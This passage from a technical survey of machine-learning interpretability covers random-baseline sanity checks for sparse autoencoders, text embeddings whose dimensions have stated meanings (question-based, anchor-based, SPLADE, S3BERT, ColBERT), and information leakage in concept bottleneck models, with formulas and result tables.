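| Dictionary kept close to random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| SAE encoder weights fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' summary, partly random SAEs score 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. But the 0.69 and 0.73 come from two different partly random versions, and neither version matched the trained SAE on both tests. On interpretability, the scores were 0.87 for a partly random SAE and 0.90 for the trained one, but when the encoder was random, only about 30% of the SAE's features scored above 0.7. Across the models and layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on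 explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The partly random versions also learned a good deal. In the version that scored 0.73 on causal editing, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of pointing at any given feature. But it can still partly align with one, since a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction chosen by training, compared with about 0.02 typically between two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space. Raising the minimum to 0.95 lowered the causal editing score only to 0.68, but that minimum still allows a cosine of 0.31 to a perpendicular direction.

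These results are more direct evidence against the metrics than against the features. If a partly random SAE scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score doesn't show that training found the model's features, though the trained features may still be right. A feature in a random direction can have an accurate label because the activations come from a trained model and similar texts have similar activations. Sparse probing has 73,728 features to choose from, so it can find one that happens to correlate with the property. Causal editing uses a trained mask to select which feature values to copy, so it can combine many features that mean little individually.

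The study's conclusion changed accordingly. The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggested that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version concludes that current metrics cannot establish that features are meaningful, and describes itself as a critique of evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomized the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores whether they were fitted to random or trained models. A feature from a random model can respond consistently to certain words, but it can't reflect anything the model learned.

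### Stricter tests and repeated training

Klotz and colleagues looked for tests that untrained SAEs would fail. They trained SAEs on embeddings from two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and matched each human-annotated attribute with the features that best predicted it. They then edited single attributes in the images, such as changing a bird's breast from solid to spotted. After this edit, the features matched with "spotted" should switch on and those matched with "solid" should switch off. Trained SAEs scored clearly above zero on this test, while untrained ones scored near zero.

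Trained SAEs therefore find features that respond to what their labels describe. The comparison was easier than the one by Korznikov and colleagues, though, because the control SAE was untrained. All the SAEs also matched the attributes much less well than linear probes did, so the embeddings held information that the features had not isolated. Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. The editing test changes the image and measures the feature, so it can check the label but cannot show whether anything downstream uses the feature.

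*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested SAE metrics on artificial data with known features. Sparse probing held up fairly well. When the task involved features the SAE was large enough to learn, probing scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely the dictionary matched the true directions. But with 16 features per probe, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, so the metric could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. A metric based on removing a classifier's bias did worse, ranking a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin found that the most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

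Another way to test a dictionary is to retrain the same SAE from a different random start and check whether the same features recur. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% do. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, shows that reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether features recur. On a small network trained to do arithmetic, the error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while dictionaries from different runs kept growing more alike for over 1,000 passes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise finds that good performance on standard tests does not guarantee reproducible features. If two runs rebuild the embeddings equally well with different features, reconstruction cannot show which set, if either, the model uses, which is the same problem that rotation raised for single coordinates.

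### Downstream tasks

If SAEs find the features a model uses, they should help people detect properties or control the model's output. In 2025 *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested them as inputs to probes under difficult conditions, such as little training data or wrong labels. According to Chanin's summary, probes on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression on the original activations. Google DeepMind reported a similar outcome on a safety-related task. A probe trained on labeled examples has an advantage because training can fit its direction to the property, while an SAE has to divide up the whole space without any information about the task.

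Other researchers have reported good classification results with SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that these findings need not conflict, since the studies differed in how they combined tokens, selected features and chose baselines. In the 2025 experiments, for example, SAE features seemed to have an advantage when their probe could use every token, but the advantage shrank once the ordinary probe could too.

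Steering results are also mixed. In the 2025 benchmark *AxBench*, which tested two Gemma-2 models, prompting steered the output better than any other method, and SAEs did worse than simple baselines. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) found that many of the features people select for steering respond to things like punctuation. It also found that steering with only the most relevant feature worked better than steering with the difference between average activations, a common baseline.

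Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They argue that its results understate how well SAEs can perform, and that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering.

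## Text embeddings whose dimensions have stated meanings

Several research groups have designed text embeddings in which each number has a meaning from the start, such as the answer to a written question or the similarity to a known text. A sparse autoencoder's features, by contrast, get their labels only after training, and someone then has to check whether each label fits. With the designed embeddings, a user can see exactly how the numbers produce a similarity score. The numbers can still be wrong, because an ordinary neural network computes them in most of these designs.

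### One yes/no question per dimension

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) proposed QA-Emb, which asks a language model a fixed list of yes/no questions about each text. The embedding is the list of answers, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The table gives an invented example with six questions. Text A is "A 2019 trial found that a new drug lowers blood pressure", and text B is "Researchers found that eating oats lowers cholesterol".

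| Question | Text A | Text B | Contribution to similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text about health? | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Does it mention a date? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is it about sports? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does it report a research finding? | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Is it a command? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does it mention food? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The embeddings are 110100 and 100101. Their dot product is 2, the number of questions with a "yes" for both texts. Each embedding has three 1s, so its length is √3 and the cosine similarity is 2 / (√3 × √3) = 2/3. Each shared "yes" contributes 1/3 and a shared "no" contributes nothing. A "yes" for only one text lowers the similarity by making that text's vector longer. This explanation of the score is exact and requires none of the backward passes that attribution methods need for a dense encoder.

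### Choosing the questions

Benara and colleagues used answers to 674 questions to predict the brain activity, measured by fMRI, of three people listening to stories. GPT-4 wrote the questions from six prompts. The predictions were 5% better than those from BERT's embeddings and 7% worse than those from the best LLaMA model. The researchers then cut the list to 29 questions with a regression method that drops uninformative inputs. For one listener, predictions from the 29 questions had an average correlation of 0.122 with the measured activity, compared with 0.118 for an older interpretable model with 985 features. One of the 29 questions asks whether a sentence describes a physical setting. Its weights were concentrated in brain regions already known to respond to places, which is some independent evidence that the question measures what it asks.

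A general-purpose embedding needs questions that separate many kinds of text. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed CQG-MBQA for this in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*. They encoded 6.8 million texts with AnglE, a dense encoder, and grouped them into 5,000 clusters. For each cluster, they showed a language model six texts from inside it, 18 from neighboring clusters and 18 from elsewhere. They then asked the model for ten questions with the answer "yes" for the six texts and "no" for the rest. For example, a question about echolocation separates whales and dolphins from sharks, while "Does it live in water?" does not.

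The language model tested each question by answering it for five new texts from the cluster and five from outside it. The question's quality was the share of "yes" answers inside the cluster minus the share outside. Sun and colleagues kept at most four questions per cluster and removed near-duplicates, which left 9,614 questions.

With so many questions, explanations become long. In standard tests of sentence similarity, the average pair of texts shared 449 "yes" answers. Oda, Chuang and colleagues shortened the explanations in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (November 2026) by arranging questions in four levels. They started with 40 broad clusters, repeatedly split each into about five, and generated questions at every level, from 213 at the top to 13,914 at the bottom. A language inference model then matched each specific question to a broader one that it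 implies. An explanation can list the broader questions instead, for example replacing one about species of flies with one about insects.

Replacing questions this way shortens the explanation without changing the embedding, but it can introduce errors. For many pairs of levels, the specific question implied the broader one in a little over two thirds of cases. The same inference model selected and evaluated the matches, so the true share could be lower.

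### Reducing the cost of the answers

Sun and colleagues estimated that having GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million articles would cost $244,551. They instead collected its answers for about 1,000 texts per question and trained a small classifier for each question to predict the answer from AnglE's embedding, which reduced the estimated cost to $41. Benara and colleagues had similarly trained one small network to answer all 674 of their questions at once. It gave the same answer as the language model 88.5% of the time and predicted brain activity almost as well, with an average correlation of 0.111, compared with 0.114 for the language model's answers.

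Each dimension of CQG-MBQA is therefore the output of a probe on a dense embedding. As in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, only the step after the probes is interpretable by design, and the encoder remains opaque. When Sun and colleagues replaced the AnglE encoder with two others of similar size, the average score on sentence similarity fell from 77.6 to 72.2 with one and 70.4 with the other.

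### Wrong answers and missing questions

Language models can give unreliable answers even when the question is clear. Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 classification datasets, and the models did worst on the question "Is the input about math research?" They answered "yes" for most of the texts that should have received a "no", which came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. An embedding dimension with this label would measure something more like "contains numbers and notation".

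The classifiers in CQG-MBQA agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 96% of the answers for new texts. But 88% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were "no", so a classifier that always output "no" would have agreed that often. When the classifiers output "yes", GPT-4o-mini agreed only 74% of the time. This figure matters more, because only questions answered "yes" for both texts add to their similarity. It may be lower on ordinary texts, since half of the texts sampled for each question came from the question's own cluster, where "yes" is common. Both figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which also makes mistakes.

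In the six-question example, suppose text B's "yes" for reporting a research finding was a mistake. Its embedding should be 100001 and the similarity 1/√6, or about 0.41, instead of 0.67. The explanation of the 0.67 score would still list the question as a shared "yes", and the contributions would add up exactly to that score.

A reader can catch such a mistake by comparing the question with the text, which is impossible with an unnamed coordinate. Checking answers this way is practical for six but not for 449. One of Oda and colleagues' examples compares the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" with an informal reply about when doctors treat low blood pressure. Both texts received a "yes" when asked whether they were likely to be used in academic settings or coursework. Both answers seem wrong, yet they add as much to the texts' similarity as the correct "yes" answers to whether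 they are about health.

The classifiers output probabilities, so performance also depends on the cutoff above which an answer counts as "yes". Oda and colleagues got the best results with a cutoff of about 0.3, which means the best-performing embeddings include "yes" answers that the classifier rated as more likely to be "no". A higher cutoff gives shorter explanations but lower accuracy on the tasks.

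Finally, the embedding leaves out whatever the questions don't cover. The sentence "A 2019 trial found that a new drug does not lower blood pressure" gets the same six answers as text A, so their similarity is 1 even though they contradict each other. A longer list of questions makes such gaps rarer, but the explanation doesn't show which ones remain.

### Similarity to anchor texts

*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) replaces the questions with 500 anchor texts. Each number in the embedding is the cosine similarity between the input and one anchor, computed with a dense encoder such as AnglE. The anchors are chosen by farthest point sampling, which keeps them varied by repeatedly adding a text far from those already chosen. The method needs no generated questions or answers. Using 200 anchors works almost as well as using 500.

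LDIR applies a linear transformation to the original dense embedding. Let u be the encoder's embedding of a text, scaled to length 1, and let each row of the matrix A be the embedding of an anchor text, scaled the same way. The LDIR embedding is then Au. Each of its coordinates is the cosine similarity between the input and one anchor text, but the opaque encoder still determines in what respects the two are similar.

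Wang and colleagues give an example with four anchors and the titles of two scientific papers, one about recognizing names in text and the other about an antenna.

| Anchor text | Title about recognizing names | Title about an antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing names and relations in text | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Predicting emotions from conversations with a tutoring program | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| An antenna for wireless services | 0.38 | 0.69 |
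| Another antenna design | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Only the high values are easy to understand. The antenna title has a similarity of 0.39 to an anchor about recognizing names, perhaps because both are titles of technical papers. The cosine similarity between the two titles, using only these four numbers, is 0.85, and the anchor about recognizing names contributes most to it. LDIR can still rank texts well, because more closely related pairs score even higher, but a list of the anchors that contributed most would mislead a reader here.

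Oda and colleagues argue that people may interpret such graded values differently, and that yes/no answers are less ambiguous. Wang and colleagues accept that LDIR loses some interpretability, because relatedness to a text is less explicit than an answer to a question. Their example suggests that anchor scores can be read as comparisons, since readers can see that the first title is closer to the first anchor than to the third. But a single score of 0.39 means little unless the reader knows what scores unrelated texts usually get.

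Wang and colleagues also tried more explicit versions. One gave each anchor four separate scores, from encoders trained for grammar, similarity, sentiment and inference. It averaged 61.4 on three similarity datasets, against 74.4 for CQG-MBQA. Another set each text's 25 highest scores to 1 and the rest to 0, which lowered the average on seven datasets from 82.8 to 75.9, slightly below CQG-MBQA's 77.6. LDIR's advantage over CQG-MBQA's questions therefore depends on graded scores, which are hard to read. Both papers measure interpretability mainly by counting the dimensions that two texts share, and leave fuller tests with human readers to future work.

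### Accuracy compared with dense encoders

The table combines results from Wang and colleagues and from Oda and colleagues. Similarity is the rank correlation with people's ratings of sentence pairs. Retrieval is nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Clustering measures how well automatic groupings match known categories. Each figure is an average over six or seven datasets, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

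| Embedding | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged word vectors (2014) | 62.7 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 (2022) | 82.3 | 58.0 | 43.1 |
| AnglE (2024) | 85.9 | 56.2 | 42.1 |
| BM25, word matching | – | 43.2 | – |
| QA-Emb, adapted by Sun and colleagues for general use | 65.2 | 17.2 | 29.0 |
| CQG-MBQA, 9,614 questions | 77.6 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
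| Hierarchical questions, top level (213) | 66.9 | 6.4 | 26.3 |
| Hierarchical questions, bottom level (13,914) | 79.3 | 31.6 | 38.0 |
| LDIR with AnglE, 500 anchors | 82.8 | 46.7 | 38.7 |

The bottom-level questions clearly beat GloVe on all three tasks. AnglE is a more informative comparison because CQG-MBQA, the hierarchical questions and this version of LDIR all start from its embeddings, so the drop from AnglE's scores is a rough measure of how much useful information is lost in the conversion. The bottom-level questions score 6.7 points lower than AnglE on similarity, 24.6 lower on retrieval and 4.1 lower on clustering. LDIR scores 3.1, 9.5 and 3.4 points lower on the same tasks.

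The question-based embeddings are weakest at retrieval, where they all do worse than BM25, a word-matching method. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, the bottom-level questions scored 25.4 and BM25 scored 68.7. This is probably because searches often depend on a particular name or technical term that no general question covers. However, in a small search test, Benara and colleagues found that adding 2,000 questions to BM25 raised its mean reciprocal rank from 0.77 to 0.80.

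These comparisons do not include the strongest current encoders. Even the tables from November 2026 have no dense encoder newer than AnglE, which has 335 million parameters. They omit Gemini Embedding 2 and encoders built from large language models, such as Qwen3 Embedding, which has a version with 8 billion parameters (*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, 2026). Nobody has measured the gap to these models on the same datasets, but it is probably larger than the gap to AnglE.

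### Weights on vocabulary words

SPLADE, an encoder for search, has one dimension for each word or word piece in its vocabulary. It uses a language model trained to predict hidden words, which at every position in a text gives a score to every word in the vocabulary. The weight of word j is:

wⱼ = maxᵢ log(1 + ReLU(sᵢⱼ))

Here sᵢⱼ is the score of word j at position i. A document that mentions only "automobile" can therefore have a weight for "car". According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), typically only 20 to 200 of about 30,000 weights are above zero. The score for a query and a document is the dot product of their weights, so a user can see how much each word contributed.

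*Latent Terms* notes that competitive search results require considerably more than the language model's word predictions. SPLADE's training therefore rewards ranking relevant documents above irrelevant ones and penalizes words with large weights across many texts. *Understanding Wacky Weights* (Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff, 2026) measured a mean reciprocal rank of 0.403 for SPLADE-v3 on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. The best of three systems that added related words to BM25 scored 0.275. SimLM, the dense encoder that Park and colleagues studied, scored 0.411, so SPLADE loses little accuracy by using readable dimensions.

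However, the weights do not always match the words' meanings. For the query "androgen receptor define", an earlier version gave a weight of 70 to "is", 68 to a comma and 56 to "the". Polyakov and colleagues also found unrelated first names among the added words, and the name "Pedro" seemed to stand for topics related to Latin America. They call an added word "wacky" if it is unimportant in the documents that the search returns. This measure is imperfect because it would also count a good synonym that those documents don't use.

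Polyakov and colleagues tested whether these words matter by removing them from the queries. On MS MARCO, removing many of the wackiest words hurt SPLADE-v3's results more than removing the same number of added words chosen at random, but this was not true of SPLADE-v2. On nine of ten other collections, the wacky words were no more useful than random ones in either version. SPLADE-v3 therefore seems to have learned special uses for some words that help mainly on the collection it was trained on. A user who sees "Pedro" in an explanation is shown its correct contribution to the score but will misunderstand what the word represents.

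When Polyakov and colleagues instead penalized the total weight within each text, SPLADE-v2 used somewhat fewer wacky words, and its mean reciprocal rank fell only slightly, from 0.342 to 0.338.

### Blocks trained to match aspects of meaning

*SBERT studies Meaning Representations* (Opitz and Frank, 2022) gives meanings to blocks of coordinates rather than to single coordinates. Its model, S3BERT, divides a 384-number embedding into 15 blocks of 16 numbers and a residual of 144 numbers. Each block stands for an aspect of meaning, such as negation or quantity, while the residual has no stated meaning.

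Opitz and Frank trained the blocks using software that converts a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom. They compared the graphs of sentence pairs on each aspect and trained each block so that its cosine similarity for a pair matched the result. A second loss kept the overall similarity close to that of the original encoder, SBERT. S3BERT's rank correlation with people's ratings on a standard benchmark was 83.7 (out of 100), slightly above SBERT's 83.1. Without the second loss, it fell to 51.7.

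The blocks captured some aspects much better than others. On pairs of similar sentences, the quantity block had a rank correlation of 74.6 with the graph comparison, while SBERT's overall similarity had 11.5. For negation, the figures were 33.0 and −2.0, so the negation block is still unreliable. Opitz and colleagues point out that only the similarity between two texts' blocks is interpretable, not the individual numbers inside a block.

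It is also unclear how much the named blocks affect the overall score. The dot product of two embeddings is the sum of the dot products of their blocks and residuals, so a block's contribution depends on the lengths of its two vectors as well as their cosine similarity. On the same benchmark, the similarity of the residuals alone had a rank correlation of 99.3 with the overall score, so the residuals could produce nearly the same ranking without the named blocks.

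One of Opitz and Frank's examples compares "two cats are looking at a window" with "a white cat looking out of a window". People rated the similarity at 0.52, while SBERT and S3BERT both scored it between 0.70 and 0.73. The quantity block had a similarity of −0.15, which correctly reflects the difference between one cat and two. But the overall score stayed high, so the block may explain the human rating better than the model's.

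### Matching texts token by token

ColBERT, another search encoder, makes the comparison readable without giving any dimension a meaning. It keeps a separate vector for every token, finds the best match in the document for each query token, and adds up the results:

score = Σ_q max_d (q · d)

Here q runs over the query's token vectors and d over the document's. Suppose the query is "cheap flights" and the document is "budget air travel". If "cheap" matches "budget" best, with a dot product of 0.8, and "flights" matches "air" best, with 0.6, the score is 1.4. A user can see both matches and exactly how much each adds to the score.

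The token vectors are dense, so the matches show which positions the score depends on, but not what the vectors have in common. Opitz and colleagues also warn that a match between two token vectors is not a match between two words, because each vector also reflects the surrounding words. The same is true of the vectors used in attributions to an encoder's later layers.

Taking the maximum also leaves out matches that score almost as high. If "travel" has a dot product of 0.6 with "air" and 0.5 with "flights", the explanation shows only the match with "air". Removing the vector for "air" would lower the score by only 0.1, although that match is listed as contributing 0.6.

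## Concept bottlenecks and the leakage of unnamed information

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts named concepts from its input and then predicts a label from those concepts alone. A model that identifies birds might estimate whether the wings are black and whether the beak is hooked, and pass only those estimates to the layer that picks the species. The concept names are supposed to describe everything that layer receives, but the estimates often carry additional information, which researchers call leakage.

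### Training and correcting a concept bottleneck

Researchers built classifiers of this kind for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, which showed a simple way to convert an existing network by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a loss that trains each neuron to predict its concept.

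Let g be the part of the network that turns an input x into predicted concepts, and let f be the label layer, which turns those concepts into a label. Each training example comes with its true concepts c and its true label y. The concept loss L_C penalizes wrong concepts and the label loss L_Y penalizes wrong labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits g to the true concepts, and separately fits f to predict labels from the true concepts. The label layer meets predicted concepts only when the model is in use.
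- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c), where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

They tested these models on grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying 200 bird species in photographs, using 112 concepts. The table gives the root mean square error for the arthritis grades.

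| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Misidentified birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. Concepts were also easier to read from the bottleneck models, which got 3% of the bird concepts wrong, than from an ordinary network, where linear probes got 9% wrong. The bird task suits this design unusually well, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, and the 112 true concepts together determine the species.

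The main attraction of a concept bottleneck is that a user can correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact, she can change that concept's value and the label layer will recompute the grade. The correction only changes a number inside the model, so it does not show whether bone spurs cause arthritis. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten concepts with their true values, the error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independently trained model did best, as expected, because its label layer had learned from true concepts.

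One jointly trained model performed slightly worse when its predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones. The weight on its concept loss, λ, was only 0.01, so training did little to make the concept values match their names.

### How an accurate concept can carry extra information

Suppose two bird species both have black wings. A model's "black wings" neuron outputs 0.99 for every photograph of species A and 0.90 for every photograph of species B. Both values round to 1, so the concept is perfectly accurate by the usual measure. But the label layer has learned to predict A above 0.95 and B below it. If a user sees the 0.90 for a photograph of species B, knows that the wings are black, and corrects the value to 1, the model misclassifies the bird as species A.

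Mutual information makes the problem precise. The mutual information I(U; V) is the number of bits by which knowing U reduces the uncertainty about V. If the two species are equally common, the uncertainty about the species is 1 bit. The true concept has the value 1 for both species, so it provides 0 bits about which one is in the photograph. The predicted value provides the whole bit. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses this difference to define two kinds of leakage:

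task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Here Y is the label, Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, and Ĉᵢ is the model's value for it. The example shows task leakage. If species A also has a long tail and species B a short one, the wing value also carries information about tail length, which is inter-concept leakage.

In Guide Labs' terms, the wing value can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful.

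Rounding the values to 0 or 1 before they reach the label layer would remove the leakage here, and the model would then have to guess between the species. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reported the same effect on artificial data whose concepts had no connection to the labels. A soft bottleneck, which passes on probabilities, still classified the data accurately, while a hard bottleneck, which passes on only zeros and ones, scored near 0.5, as expected.

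Leakage is more serious when someone relies on correcting the concept values. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts covers. The model may therefore learn to encode signs of spread in the value for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

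### Leakage scores and the effect of corrections

Parisini and colleagues turned the two definitions into scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept i is:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

Dividing by H(Y), the uncertainty about the label, keeps the score between 0 and 1. The black-wings neuron scores (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) similarly measures how much more information two predicted concepts share than the two true concepts do. The model's overall scores are averages over its concepts.

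Checking whether the scores matter requires a measure of the damage that corrections do. Parisini and colleagues replaced all of a model's concepts with the true ones, measured its accuracy, and subtracted this from the accuracy of a label layer trained on true concepts. A damage of 0 means that the model uses true concepts as well as it could. The table shows pairs of models trained on artificial data. Some pass probabilities to the label layer, and others pass raw scores (logits).

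| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

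Accuracy cannot distinguish the models within a pair, even though correcting the last model's concepts reduces its accuracy by two thirds. The leakage scores identified the worse model in all three pairs.

Across a larger set of models in eight settings, CTL's correlation with the damage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and ICL's from 0.41 to 0.86. The correlation for an older score, computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the others' values, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Six of the settings used artificial data. On the two real datasets, CTL's correlation was 0.72 for birds and 0.49 for skin lesions. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in damage, so a high score is a useful warning but not a reliable estimate of how much damage a particular correction will do.

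*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a simpler check. It trains one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the model's concepts. If the second does better, the model's concepts must contain information about the label that the true concepts lack.

Watching how a model responds to corrections is a less complete test. A bad response reveals leakage, but a model can respond well and still leak. Concept embedding models, for example, often respond well. They represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. Yet on the bird dataset their accuracy stays about the same when training uses only a tenth of the concepts, so the vectors must carry much of the information the missing concepts would have supplied.

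### What causes leakage, and what removing it costs

Parisini and colleagues tested several causes of leakage. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Leakage was higher when the concept values could encode more than a yes or no, as logits can. It also rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the label layer was too simple for the task. A linear label layer cannot represent a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present", so training distorts the concept values until a linear rule works.

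Hard, independently trained bottlenecks avoid leakage but are somewhat less accurate. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) found that the hard version was 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the soft version on three sets of photographs.

Park's own model keeps the concepts binary but accounts for which ones tend to occur together. In this model, each image belongs to one of several hidden classes, and the concepts are independent within a class. Suppose there are two equally likely classes, and a black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second. The initial probability of a black throat is 0.5. If a user confirms that the crown is black, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first class to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Correcting the crown therefore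 also improves the estimate for the throat, whereas in an ordinary bottleneck it would change only the crown.

This model identified 72.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 67.5% for the soft bottleneck and 67.3% for the hard one. It also did better than both on the other two sets of photographs. Legitimate relationships between concepts can evidently provide some of the accuracy that soft models gain from leakage.

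Another approach is to penalize leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a bottleneck built on CLIP's image and text embeddings to sort news articles by topic. Without the penalty, concepts with more task leakage also had more inter-concept leakage, and the most poorly predicted concepts had the most task leakage. Adding a version of the CTL score to the loss greatly reduced leakage.

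The result depends on the concept labels, though. A language model proposed the concepts, and software, rather than human annotators, scored each article by how similar its embeddings were to those of the concept names. A low leakage score shows that the model's concepts contain little beyond these similarity scores, but if the similarity scores are wrong, the concepts will be wrong too.

### Concept layers on a frozen encoder

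The same doubt affects most post-hoc concept bottlenecks, including the method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. These models add a concept layer and a label layer to a finished encoder, and developers usually judge them by how accurately they predict labels. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tested that practice by replacing the concept directions with random ones. With more random directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Models with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

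The two-number encoder from the discussion of probes shows why this happens. Its embedding is (s, t), for sentiment and topic, and its output layer computes the score 2s. Take two arbitrary directions and call the results concepts:

c₁ = 0.6s + 0.8t

c₂ = 0.8s − 0.6t

Someone could name c₁ and c₂ "formal" and "recent", although they measure neither formality nor recency. Since 0.6c₁ + 0.8c₂ = s, a label layer that computes 1.2c₁ + 1.6c₂ gets exactly the original score. Its weights would appear to show that formality and recency make a review positive.

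Schmalwasser and colleagues give the general formula. Suppose the encoder's embeddings have d numbers but all lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, and let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. Let P be a random matrix that turns an embedding a into K concept scores, c = Pa. If K is at least m, then with probability 1:

a = U(PU)⁺c

The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which here undoes multiplication by PU. If the original classifier multiplied the embedding by a matrix W, a linear label layer with weights WU(PU)⁺ reproduces its predictions exactly. The number of concepts only has to match the dimension of the subspace, which may be much smaller than d. Real embeddings fit such a subspace only approximately. In the experiments, a linear decoder reconstructed them more accurately as the number of random concepts grew.

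A trained label layer can thus compensate for meaningless concepts. To test whether the concepts themselves were right, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of objects with known shapes, colors and textures, whose combinations form 36 classes. They compared the trained label layer with a fixed rule that picks the class described by the concept names, so that "red", "striped" and "square" give the class of red striped squares.

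| How the concept layer was trained | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with trained label layer | Accuracy with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Images that look very different, true labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Images from the task, true labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Images from the task, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
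| Images from the task, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained label layer was almost perfect in every case, while the fixed rule fell as low as 0.04, close to the 0.03 expected from guessing. The fixed rule cannot use leaked information, so its failures come from the concepts. Grounding DINO, a program that finds described objects in images, often missed concepts that were present. Its concept accuracy was still 0.85, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image.

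The second row shows the effect of shifted data. Developers often learn a concept such as "striped" from a separate collection of labeled pictures, and the direction that identifies stripes there may not identify them in the images the model will be used on. A developer can estimate this risk without concept labels for the task by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The easier the sets were to separate, the more the concepts' accuracy dropped from the first to the second, with a correlation above 0.9.

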